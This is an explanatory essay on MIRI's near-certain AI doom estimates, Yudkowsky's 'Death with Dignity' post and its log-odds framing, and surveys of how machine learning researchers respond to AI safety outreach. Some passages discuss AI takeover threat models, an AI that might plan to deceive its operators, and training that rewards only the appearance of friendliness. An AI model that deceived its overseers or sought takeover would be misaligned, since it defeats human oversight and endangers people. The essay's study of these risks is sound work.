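# Near-certain AI doom estimates, MIRI's "Death with Dignity" post, and machine learning researchers' willingness to engage

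## What did MIRI say about humanity's chances, and when?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the danger artificial intelligence (AI) could pose to human survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. On 1 April 2022 he published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" (the Dignity post). He wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive advanced AI and should aim to die with slightly more dignity.

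Machine learning researchers are among the people who could act on such a warning. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and today's leading AI systems come from it. How the message affected these researchers' willingness to engage with AI risk is an open question. They may have taken it as fatalism that no evidence could change, as a sincere and candid statement, or as a reason to work on something else. Engagement can also be partial, since a researcher can listen to an argument or answer it without agreeing, and can agree without ever working on the problem.

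Nobody appears to have directly tested what machine learning researchers do after seeing an estimate above 90%. A chronology of MIRI's statements can only show what researchers could have heard, and from whom.

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future. A near-certain estimate is a p(doom) above 90%. Surveys word the event differently, so two people's estimates may not refer to the same outcome. The technical problem behind the worry is AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. MIRI is mostly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, and with the smarter-than-human systems that might follow.

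MIRI's founders originally wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, according to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Few others worked on the problem in the early years. Clarifying a remark in a *Financial Times* piece, MIRI once put the number of people in the world doing explicit technical research on it at about five, counting some people as fractions. They included Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who later became its executive director. These two men made most of the public statements about humanity's chances.

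### 2014 to 2021

The earliest figure is from 2014, when the *Financial Times* paraphrased Soares, who did not yet run MIRI, as seeing only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Converting that into a p(doom) of 95% requires assuming that somebody will build advanced AI and that, without sufficient safeguards, it will end in catastrophe.

Soares did not stay at 5% either. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, recalled after the Dignity post that for at least one period Soares had given humanity a double-digit chance of success. A conference in Puerto Rico had impressed him with its cooperative spirit and with how well some key people seemed to understand the problem. He lowered his estimate when the political situation worsened, and again when he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. Yudkowsky wrote in the Dignity post that survival had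 once seemed nearer to 50%. Both accounts are recollections from years later, so they are weak evidence for the exact numbers but better evidence that the estimates used to rise as well as fall.

The next public statement, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), gives no probability. In it, Soares wrote that a research project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The project had sought foundations for an alignable AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the standard machine learning procedure of repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. By "largely failed" Soares meant only that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the work to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he was one of many at MIRI who still had some hope in the theory.

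This was a judgement about one line of research, not an estimate of humanity's chances. In the same update, MIRI also reported that its research leadership remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals from anyone, and that losing confidence in its own approach had not improved its opinion of the alternatives.

Yudkowsky went further in November 2021, in a written discussion of what people could still do about AGI. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only prepare for a miracle, meaning a favourable development that contradicted his model of the situation. When another participant asked how he would reassign the field's researchers, he first answered that he did not know. He also talked about trying to die with more dignity, about five months before the "Death with Dignity" post appeared on April Fools'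 Day.

### From the Dignity post to the book

In the Dignity post, Yudkowsky wrote of a 0% chance of survival, and its April Fools' Day date let readers wonder how much of it he meant. Bensinger answered them in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed. As far as Bensinger knew, the only jokes were the title and the closing exchange about whether the post was an April Fools' joke, and the rest was an honest account of what Yudkowsky believed. Bensinger added that the 0% was colloquial. Yudkowsky's proposal to measure progress by doublings of the chance of survival also requires a chance above zero, since doubling zero leaves it unchanged.

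In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He made his near-certainty clearer there by saying he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in building one that was "less than roughly certain to kill everybody", and that reducing the risk from there to under 5% would probably take only slightly more effort. So he expected a powerful AGI built with the techniques of the day to kill everyone with a probability close to 1.

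He also denied that alignment was impossible in principle. He guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he thought they lacked time and would not get to try again after a fatal mistake. His estimate in *AGI Ruin* therefore applies to the present course and to others easily reached from it.

Until 2023, MIRI aimed its outreach mostly at technical audiences. That February, Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and in March he wrote an article for *TIME* which, according to MIRI, was the magazine's highest-traffic page for a week. In the article he asked for an indefinite worldwide stop to new large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models. His forecast was again conditional: "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". If governments did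 agree to stop, he wrote, there would be a chance. Commenters on the article supplied the percentages themselves, putting his probability of doom at above 99% or at about 100%, in one case on the condition that business went on as usual.

At the start of 2024 MIRI published its first strategy update in three years, under a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. The update is the nearest thing to an official estimate, though it is expressed in words rather than numbers. MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction from loss of control to smarter-than-human AI. It thought efforts to change government policy were also very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of. MIRI found the outlook "a little less bleak" than a year earlier because the public and policymakers had responded to the warnings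 better than its staff had expected.

In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) repeated that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Because these two estimates moved in opposite directions, a single p(doom) for MIRI would hide most of what had changed.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like the sentence in *TIME*, the title is a conditional prediction with no hedging. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, endorsed the book's position that year but warned that he could not speak with authority for either author. He thought the events of the previous ten years had, on the whole, strengthened the case for concern. By contrast, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention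 Agency, cut his probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

### Five answers from inside MIRI

The little data on whether the rest of MIRI's staff shared its leaders' outlook predates the Dignity post. In May 2021 Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 replied. One asked about the effect of too little technical safety research. The other, which comes closer to p(doom), asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

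Five people who gave MIRI as their affiliation answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The median answer among all respondents was 30%.

The wording covers more than extinction. A future in which people live well but fall far short of what they might have achieved could count as "drastically less", and one respondent complained about this ambiguity. The word "intended" was also ambiguous. A respondent who answered 96% (not necessarily the one from MIRI) expected that the people deploying a lethal system might not care what it did, but still counted the resulting deaths as unintended. The respondent wrote that the answer might otherwise have been more like 85%, which is below the 90% line.

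The five answers show disagreement within MIRI, since they include both 66%, or odds of about two to one in favour of a bad outcome, and 98%, or odds of 49 to one. They are not enough to establish the average view there. Bensinger had sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and the other 12 either did not reply or replied without naming their employer, as 17 of the 44 respondents did. The five answers have a mean of 80%. If the other 12 people had all answered 0%, the mean for the whole group would be about 24%, and if they had all answered 100%, it would be about 94%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the five answers alone cannot narrow the range, because the people who chose to reply may differ from those who did not. Bensinger made the same point and warned that the sample could be skewed either way.

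### Whose estimate was it?

"MIRI's probability above 90%" safely describes Yudkowsky's view from 2022 onwards, provided one adds that he meant the course the world was on. It is a fair reading of Soares's view in 2025, though his earlier figures varied. It is false as a description of the whole research staff, at least for 2021, when three of the five who answered gave 70% or below. Bensinger did not think the range of views had changed much by spring 2022.

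In the same comment on the Dignity post, Bensinger wrote that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low, and that MIRI would continue to make its decisions accordingly. But MIRI did not require its researchers to share this view or to think in terms of dying with dignity, and they could choose their research directions without sign-off from Yudkowsky or Soares. Bensinger also said it was obviously false that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk.

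These differences persisted in 2024, when MIRI wrote in its strategy update that its people had different levels of hope for technical research. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in the update. She wanted research to keep a substantial share of the effort, and she expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies and building an academic consensus than from quick regulation. In an autumn 2023 poll, most MIRI researchers had also estimated when AGI would arrive. The median estimate was nine years away, but one researcher said 52 years. A commenter on the strategy update wrote that some people at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares, without saying who or by how much.

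The title of the Dignity post announced a strategy in MIRI's name and showed little of this variety. Bensinger himself could not see how a high p(doom), or a way of coping with one, amounted to a strategy. A reader who pressed him on it reported widespread misunderstanding, with at least a few people in every part of the alignment field no longer sure what MIRI was about. Those people followed the subject closely. A machine learning researcher who knew only the title would have had good reason to mistake one man's estimate for MIRI's position.

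## What does the "Death with Dignity" post argue?

The "Death with Dignity" post opens with a two-sentence summary that sounds like surrender. In it, Yudkowsky calls survival "unattainable" and writes that humanity is obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, "or even go out with much of a fight".

In the body of the post, Yudkowsky asked people to keep raising humanity's chance of survival, however small, and to stop relying on the hope of success for motivation. The confusion comes largely from the word "dignity". In ordinary use, a patient who chooses to die with dignity may refuse treatment that could prolong life. Yudkowsky defined dignity as almost the opposite, a measure of how far someone has improved humanity's odds. The definition comes well into a long post, so a reader who stopped at the summary knew only the ordinary meaning.

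Yudkowsky redefined "dignity" for a psychological reason. If the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it leaves it close to zero, and few people find that motivating, but they can still gain dignity. One sympathetic reader described this as replacing a goal with only two outcomes, survival or extinction, with one where a little more is always possible. Yudkowsky thought, for example, that it was more dignified for an AGI project's managers to hear of the danger and go ahead anyway than for nobody to have tried to warn them.

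He also gave a practical reason, which he called the real subtext. His model of the situation might be wrong in a way that made the problem easier, and people could only exploit such luck if they had already done serious work. He played down this possibility, writing that when engineers misunderstand rocketry, the rocket is more likely to explode sooner than to fly better than planned.

### The arithmetic of dignity

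Yudkowsky measured dignity in the log odds of humanity's survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. He described a bit as a doubling of the probability, which is nearly the same when the probability is tiny. The two differ more at higher probabilities. Doubling a 50% probability would make survival certain, while doubling the odds would not.

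One bit has very different effects depending on the starting point:

| Chance of survival before | Odds before | Odds after one more bit | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | about 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |

Bits also add up, so ten of them would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to slightly better than even. Yudkowsky accepted that enough projects of this kind would mean survival, but he expected only a handful, each worth a few bits, and plenty of bad news in the meantime.

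The chance of survival plotted against its log odds forms an S-shaped logistic curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky had used this image since at least November 2017, when he published *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In the Dignity post, he placed humanity in the curve's "basement".

The slope of the curve is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and 0.0196 when it is 2%. The same small push therefore raises the chance about 13 times as much at 50% as at 2%. A hundredth of a bit adds 0.173 percentage points at 50% and 0.0136 at 2%. Measured in log odds, the two gains are equal, because a hundredth of a bit is the same step from any starting point.

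Log odds are useful for comparing pieces of research. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose work the post dismisses, disagreed with most of its factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the idea of valuing actions in log odds. He imagined a great research success that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The risk would halve by Christiano's estimate and fall by only about a hundredth by Yudkowsky's, but the changes in log odds are close, at about 1.2 and 1.0 bits. The two could then agree on how much the research had helped while still disagreeing about how doomed humanity was. Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. Finding the right digit out of ten on one dial gives 3.3 bits, whether the lock has three dials or ten.

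Bits are less useful to a machine learning researcher deciding whether to spend years on alignment. That researcher wants to know how much the work could change the outcome, which depends on the slope of the success curve, or how much each bit raises the probability of survival. Yudkowsky decided how hard to work in the same way. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. If only bits mattered, he would have had no reason to ease off as the odds worsened.

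One commenter also found a mathematical fault in treating log odds as the goal. Suppose a coin flip decides whether humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%. The overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a fixed 0.5%. But the average log odds are the same as for a fixed chance of about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log odds would choose the fixed 0.5%, the worse option. They might even avoid learning how bad things were, because finding out would spread the possible chances and so lower the average log odds.

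Yudkowsky answered in the comments with a comparison to gambling. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet should not risk everything on a 51% chance of doubling the money, because there is a 49% chance of losing it all and being unable to bet again. He wrote that the long-run goal is to maximize the absolute probability of survival, and that log odds are a guide to short-term choices until that probability is no longer very low. This meets the objection, since it makes log odds a rule of thumb for people who already believe that the chance is very low and that more opportunities will come. A reader suggested adding the explanation to the post.

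### Is humanity at the bottom of the curve?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disputed the post's starting point in 2023, writing that we "aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". He argued that what he called "success without dignity" was possible. Even if the groups working on existential risk from AI gained almost no size or influence and made no surprising discoveries, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%.

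The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to help, because one bit raises the probability of survival from 10% to about 18%, roughly 80 times the gain from one bit when the probability starts at 0.1%.

Karnofsky thought that an AI takeover is a fairly specific event, so the burden of proof lies with people who are nearly certain of it. He then described how things could go well. The first powerful systems might be only about as capable as people, and making them safe might be easy, though he thought it might also be fiendishly hard. The leading models of the time were trained mostly to predict large amounts of human text, with a little reinforcement learning afterward, which rewards a system for good results. He thought such training might give them human-like concepts without ambitions of their own. Developers could also train some AI systems to look for dangers in others.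 If safe systems came to outnumber dangerous ones, people could use them to do alignment research, monitor other systems, and demonstrate the danger convincingly enough to persuade governments.

He admitted that many people would find this picture vague and wishful. Part of it is also out of date, because developers have moved towards rewarding systems for the outcomes of long tasks, as he warned they probably would.

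He found three objections plausible but gave each a probability under 50%: that AI might quickly become far more capable than its supervisors, that even human-level systems might need dangerous ambitions, and that a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. Those figures still allow for a lot of pessimism. If the three were independent, each had a probability of 49%, and any one were enough for a takeover, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 13%. That is slightly above Karnofsky's 10% and well above Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate.

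A person can give Karnofsky's view some weight without agreeing with it. A researcher might be 90% confident in a model that puts the chance of survival at 0.1%, and give the other 10% to a model that puts it at 50%. Work worth one bit under either model would then raise the expected chance of survival by about 1.8 percentage points, with about 95% of that gain coming from the 50% model. So even a fairly convinced pessimist can have a good reason to work on the problem.

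### Effort without false hope

The rest of the post is mostly questions and answers. The first question is whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless battle. Yudkowsky replied, "Don't be ridiculous. How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" He added that fighting slightly longer earned slightly more dignity, as long as people did not fool themselves about the probable result.

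Yudkowsky then warned against a tempting form of self-deception, in which someone with a clever plan acts as if the unlikely assumption behind it were true, because everybody dies if it is false. He objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption and tend to assume away each new unpleasant fact they meet. A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, can work in only one world out of a thousand. He also thought that people were unlikely to guess correctly which improbable assumption would turn out to be true, and that such plans took resources away from work that would help in the world as it probably is.

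Christiano agreed with this part. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he warned that even if alignment turns out to be easy, someone who assumes it is will probably be wrong about why. He recommended maximising the log odds of success as a more reliable way to benefit from lucky breaks. His advice allows researchers to give weight to a hopeful model, as long as their work would also be of some use if that model is wrong.

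Yudkowsky also sharply discounted plans' apparent chances of success. He wrote that if a plan in an unknown and untested field seems to have a 40% chance of working, it has a 0% chance in real life. A plan that seemed certain to work even to him might have about a 50% chance. He defended this by comparing alignment to rocket prototypes and computer security, where things go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. He did not cite a record of past forecasts to justify such a large discount, and a reader who rejects it has much less reason to accept his near-certainty.

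His case against panic was mostly strategic. He argued that when people run through the streets wailing, others come to associate the belief in doom with people who can't control their emotions, which leaves everyone in a worse position if an unexpected hope appears. He told readers who had to break down to do it in private or with a trusted friend.

He was equally opposed to lying about how much hope there was, whether to keep people calm or to raise money. If good people lie, others can learn nothing from what they say, and good people lose the ability to coordinate. A group that had misled everybody for years could not regain their trust when it needed their help. He also rejected desperate and unethical schemes because they would not save the world, and wrote that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure".

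Frank talk might still drive some readers to desperation. Yudkowsky answered that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people and it had not worked particularly well. He now thought humanity would come closer to surviving if people could discuss the matter openly, so he meant the post to be candid. Some readers lost motivation after reading it, while others gained it. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), kept the aim of maximising log odds but found the "dignity" framing depressing.

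### The April Fools' answer

Although the post says much about honesty, Yudkowsky ends it evasively. An imagined reader asks whether the whole thing is an April Fools' joke. He replies, "Why, of course!", then corrects himself and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters become that desperate. When the reader asks which version to believe, he tells them to decide by working out what is true.

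The exchange then becomes unkind. The reader wants somebody else to settle the question, so Yudkowsky points to the "very serious people" who say that AGI is thirty years away and there is plenty of time. When the reader asks whether Yudkowsky's own view deserves at least a small probability, he replies that he would rather such a person didn't give it one, except as a reason to stay out of the way of "those gloomy people".

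In the comment explaining which parts of the post were jokes, Bensinger denied that the post was a preview of something Yudkowsky might say later. He guessed that it appeared when it did because Yudkowsky and Soares had become more pessimistic and less sure which concrete actions would help most, and had come to think success was more likely if the community around them spoke more candidly.

Yudkowsky endorsed the comment, so it is good evidence of what he intended but much weaker evidence of what readers understood. The person Bensinger was answering told him that nobody should be surprised at the confusion when there were jokes about which parts were jokes. Another commenter said it had taken a long time to work out whether the post gave Yudkowsky's real thoughts, and hesitated to call it candid. Sceptical readers could also easily use the joke to dismiss everything above it, and Yudkowsky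 had said he wanted to leave some readers "an easy line of retreat".

### What it told machine learning researchers about their field

Yudkowsky judged people and laboratories by name right at the start of the post. He wrote that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, destroyed the world. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, studies what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought that, at current rates of progress, this research would at best let somebody at DeepMind give a highly speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators.

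In his scenario, the managers would then ask what to do about the warning, and nobody would know. They would have reasons to carry on, since the warning might be mistaken, rivals were close behind, and nothing could help anyway if the gloomy predictions were right. The warning signal would soon vanish. In this account, research that detects a danger achieves little unless somebody also knows how to build a system without it.

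Later in the post, Yudkowsky was more favorable to Olah. He asked readers to imagine a world without Olah and concluded that people there would be much less likely even to try to read an AI's intentions. By Yudkowsky's measure, Olah had earned dignity even though his work would probably fail to save anyone. Yudkowsky gave Christiano no such credit, although five months earlier he had called Christiano one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas and said that with ten more like him "something might go right". In that earlier discussion he was harsher about nearly everyone else, saying they were avoiding the hard problems and choosing projects they knew would succeed and lead to a publishable paper.

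In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky predicted that if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and held back, Facebook AI Research would destroy the world about a year later, though he put a question mark after the year. He still considered their restraint dignified. On this view, a researcher who persuaded an employer to stop would gain humanity only perhaps a year. The argument assumes that at least one capable competitor will always continue, so it does not apply to a halt that binds every laboratory. Yudkowsky also denied in the post that the problem was mainly social or political, though by 2024 MIRI expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research.

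The post gives a machine learning researcher little technical argument to examine. The main exception is one sentence about the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Yudkowsky claimed that a loss function which rewards the appearance of friendliness will not produce an AI that stays friendly once its abilities extend far beyond the situations it trained on. A researcher could dispute that claim or try to test it, but Yudkowsky did not defend it in the post. His longer list of reasons came two months later in *AGI Ruin*, so a researcher who read the Dignity post first would have seen his conclusion about their field before his main arguments for it.

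The post also did not clearly invite readers to join the work. Yudkowsky wrote that a more dignified planet would have found the truly difficult problems and put thousands of brilliant young people to work on them instead of steering them into theoretical physics, but he did not explain where such a person should start. Bensinger did, in a reply far down the comments. He recommended looking for ways to understand the models that current methods produce, or for other methods that produce more understandable ones, and building teams able to run first-rate machine learning experiments. He also saw good reasons for more people to try solving the alignment problem themselves, even if they started out expecting to fail.

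## How do machine learning researchers react when AI safety is introduced through extinction?

The closest direct evidence comes from Marius Hobbhahn, a student who spent several years raising AI safety with other academics in Tübingen, Germany. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with PhD students, ranging from short chats to invited talks. Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they disliked alarmism and took him less seriously when he opened with the risk of extinction.

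Conversations went better when Hobbhahn opened with technical problems. He would point out that it is hard to see why a machine learning system behaves as it does, or that a system may fail on inputs unlike those in its training. Sometimes he asked people to think about how quickly language models were improving, and what could go wrong in ten years if nobody understood or controlled such a system. Many of the conversations still reached extinction after about half an hour.

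He thought that when he brought up extinction first, some people suspected him of "Pascal's mugging", using an enormous possible loss to demand attention for something very improbable, and others thought he was just signalling. He sympathised, because he was sceptical himself of claims that nuclear power plants or the overuse of fertiliser would end civilisation, and could not think of a detailed way for either to happen. Listeners who know of no detailed way for AI to cause extinction tend to conclude that the speaker wants attention or does not do serious research.

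Listeners can't accuse a speaker who puts the chance of doom at 99% of relying on a tiny probability, but they have even more reason to ask how doom would happen. "Death with Dignity" mostly left that question for *AGI Ruin*. "Death with Dignity" was also a blog post, and Hobbhahn found that PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously, though they did take papers seriously, even before peer review.

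One reader asked whether Hobbhahn's own poster, which mentioned "catastrophic outcomes", was alarmist. Hobbhahn replied that how one talks about extinction matters a great deal. He considered it clearly more persuasive to say that there are plausible arguments for the risk but even experts are highly uncertain than to say "We're all gonna die". This was the closest he came to discussing near-certainty, and he did not describe trying the blunt version on anyone.

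His evidence is limited because he chose each opening, judged the reactions himself, and did not report how often each opening worked. His conversations also became easier over the years, perhaps because his pitch improved, he became more senior, or AI had visibly progressed. If he used technical openings more in later years, those changes may explain some of their apparent advantage. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, though he had talked with only a few of them. A commenter who had discussed AI safety with roughly 30 to 50 faculty members found that conservative academics often responded well to arguments about extinction.

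### Eight introductions to AI safety

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) randomly selected authors from the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 people took part. They all went through the same eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative.

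The eight pieces were by Jacob Steinhardt, Vael Gates, Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. The table lists them in overall order. In the other columns, 1 marks the highest-rated group, and pieces with the same number had roughly equal ratings. Gates and Burns did not rank Christiano's piece for agreement.

| Piece, from most to least preferred | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
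|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | 4 | – | 4 |
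| Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The participants preferred technical pieces that machine learning researchers had written for their colleagues. In written comments, they repeatedly asked for realism and empirical evidence, and complained about speculation, philosophical approaches, and a focus on existential risk or fear. One reader of the results suggested that Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces, which came last, might be the two most direct about existential risk.

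But Gates's talk came second, and according to its transcript, the first 23 minutes cover recent progress in AI, researchers' forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and the case that a misaligned AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. The rest is about what machine learning researchers told Gates in interviews. So researchers can like a piece that argues for existential risk, at least when it also takes their colleagues' opinions seriously.

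Small differences in the ranking are weak evidence that researchers preferred one piece to another. Steinhardt's posts had a mean liking score of 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4. A reader calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time even if the two were equally well liked. That calculation treated the scores as if they came from different people, but the same people rated both, so a test comparing each person's two scores would have been more suitable.

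Carlsmith's talk may have done badly partly because participants could see the authors' names, and Carlsmith is a philosopher. Participants also followed a fixed order, and his talk was the first in-depth argument that advanced AI is a serious risk, so they may have had objections that softened by the time they reached later pieces. Length probably doesn't explain the result, because Gates and Burns allowed 30 minutes for his talk, the same as for Steinhardt's posts, and 45 minutes for Gates's talk.

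Researchers can also like a piece without taking AI risk seriously. Steinhardt's posts say little about existential risk, and one reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and keep working as before. The participants may have preferred some pieces only because agreeing with them required accepting less.

The ratings are even weaker evidence of how researchers react to near-certain estimates. None of the eight pieces was by MIRI, and Carlsmith's own probability was far below 90%, so the low ratings his piece received cannot show that researchers dislike such estimates. The reading list also included a short document of AI timelines and risk projections, which may have contained some very high figures, but Gates and Burns did not ask for ratings of it.

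### What safety specialists think puts people off

People who work on AI safety often assume that extreme pessimism repels outsiders. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of FAR AI, a research organisation. Asked about the movement's mistakes, four said that some people push views that are too extreme or weird. McLean's examples include Yudkowsky's excessive confidence that things will go wrong and the protest style of the campaign group PauseAI. McLean does not say how many of the four had Yudkowsky in mind.

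One of the 17, David Krueger, explicitly rejected this worry. He thought safety advocates were too scared of sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which he considered good for getting attention and making the concern clear. The specialists complained more often about the style of argument. Nine said the movement relied too much on abstract theory, including Yudkowsky's, a criticism similar to those Gates and Burns heard from machine learning authors. Two added that jargon such as "p(doom)" could put newcomers off.

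These are second-hand impressions. Everyone McLean interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so none of them was describing their own reason for staying away. McLean approached several people at MIRI, but none was available to answer the criticism. The other 13 interviewees did not necessarily disagree with these four, because the subject did not come up in every interview.

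### From agreement to work

Hobbhahn found that researchers who agreed that AI safety was a big problem, and knew they could contribute, still rarely changed their work. Many preferred to redescribe their existing research to sound more like safety. They also knew that switching could damage an academic career, since they might struggle to publish or to get other academics to take them seriously. He had the most success suggesting work close to what they already did. For example, he would point someone who worked on neural networks towards interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks.

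Vael Gates found a similar gap between agreeing with safety arguments and working on safety in interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, shortly before the Dignity post appeared. Of the 97, 92 were drawn from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML. The interviews began with the benefits and risks of AI rather than with extinction, then turned to when AGI might arrive, and then to an imaginary AI chief executive that pursues its instructions in ways its designers did not intend. At some point, 55 of the researchers accepted the argument that such failures would be dangerous.

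Gates asked people about working on alignment, and 55 answered (not the same 55). Of these, 13 were potentially interested, though almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or better incentives. Those who were not interested mostly said that the problem was not theirs to solve, that they wanted to see examples in current systems, or that they were not close enough to the forefront of such research. Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, so the true level of interest was probably lower.

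In a small group of 50 people who gave usable answers on both questions, accepting the alignment argument made almost no difference to willingness to work on alignment. Among those who had accepted the argument, 68% did not want to work on alignment, compared with 69% of those who had not.

Stated interest did not predict later behaviour well either. At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of those 12 had told Gates they might be interested in alignment. The numbers are small, though, and "something new" is vague.

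Arkose, a nonprofit that Gates founded, later tried a more direct approach. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held one-on-one calls, averaging 37 minutes, with 311 experienced machine learning professionals. They introduced existential and catastrophic risks from AI, then discussed research that suited the person's expertise, along with jobs, funding and training. About half of the participants gave feedback right after the call, and 78% of those said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety.

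Most participants in Arkose's calls expected only a modest effect. *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* broke down 86 responses after the first 161 calls. About 62% felt that the call had saved them up to three months, 14% said it had saved them three to twelve months, and three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of direction.

The participants in Arkose's calls had also chosen to take part. Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 professionals a week, and 2.3% responded. There was no comparison group, and participants may have answered kindly because the staff had just spent half an hour helping them. Still, the calls make it hard to believe that merely mentioning existential risk drives machine learning professionals away. Arkose's staff followed the warning with something participants could do, which "Death with Dignity" largely failed to offer.

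Arkose closed because it could not find funding. Its representative guessed that the funders who turned it down might fear that poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety, but the funders had given Arkose very little feedback.

### MIRI's case in front of an audience

At least one study has surveyed people before and after they heard MIRI's message, though they were not machine learning researchers. In March 2026 Soares, now MIRI's president, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event, with matched answers from 89 of about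 180 people.

The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The audience was worried from the start, with a median answer in the range of 40–60%. Afterwards the median was in the range of 60–80%. The change depended on how much people had already heard:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Mean change in percentage points |
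|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

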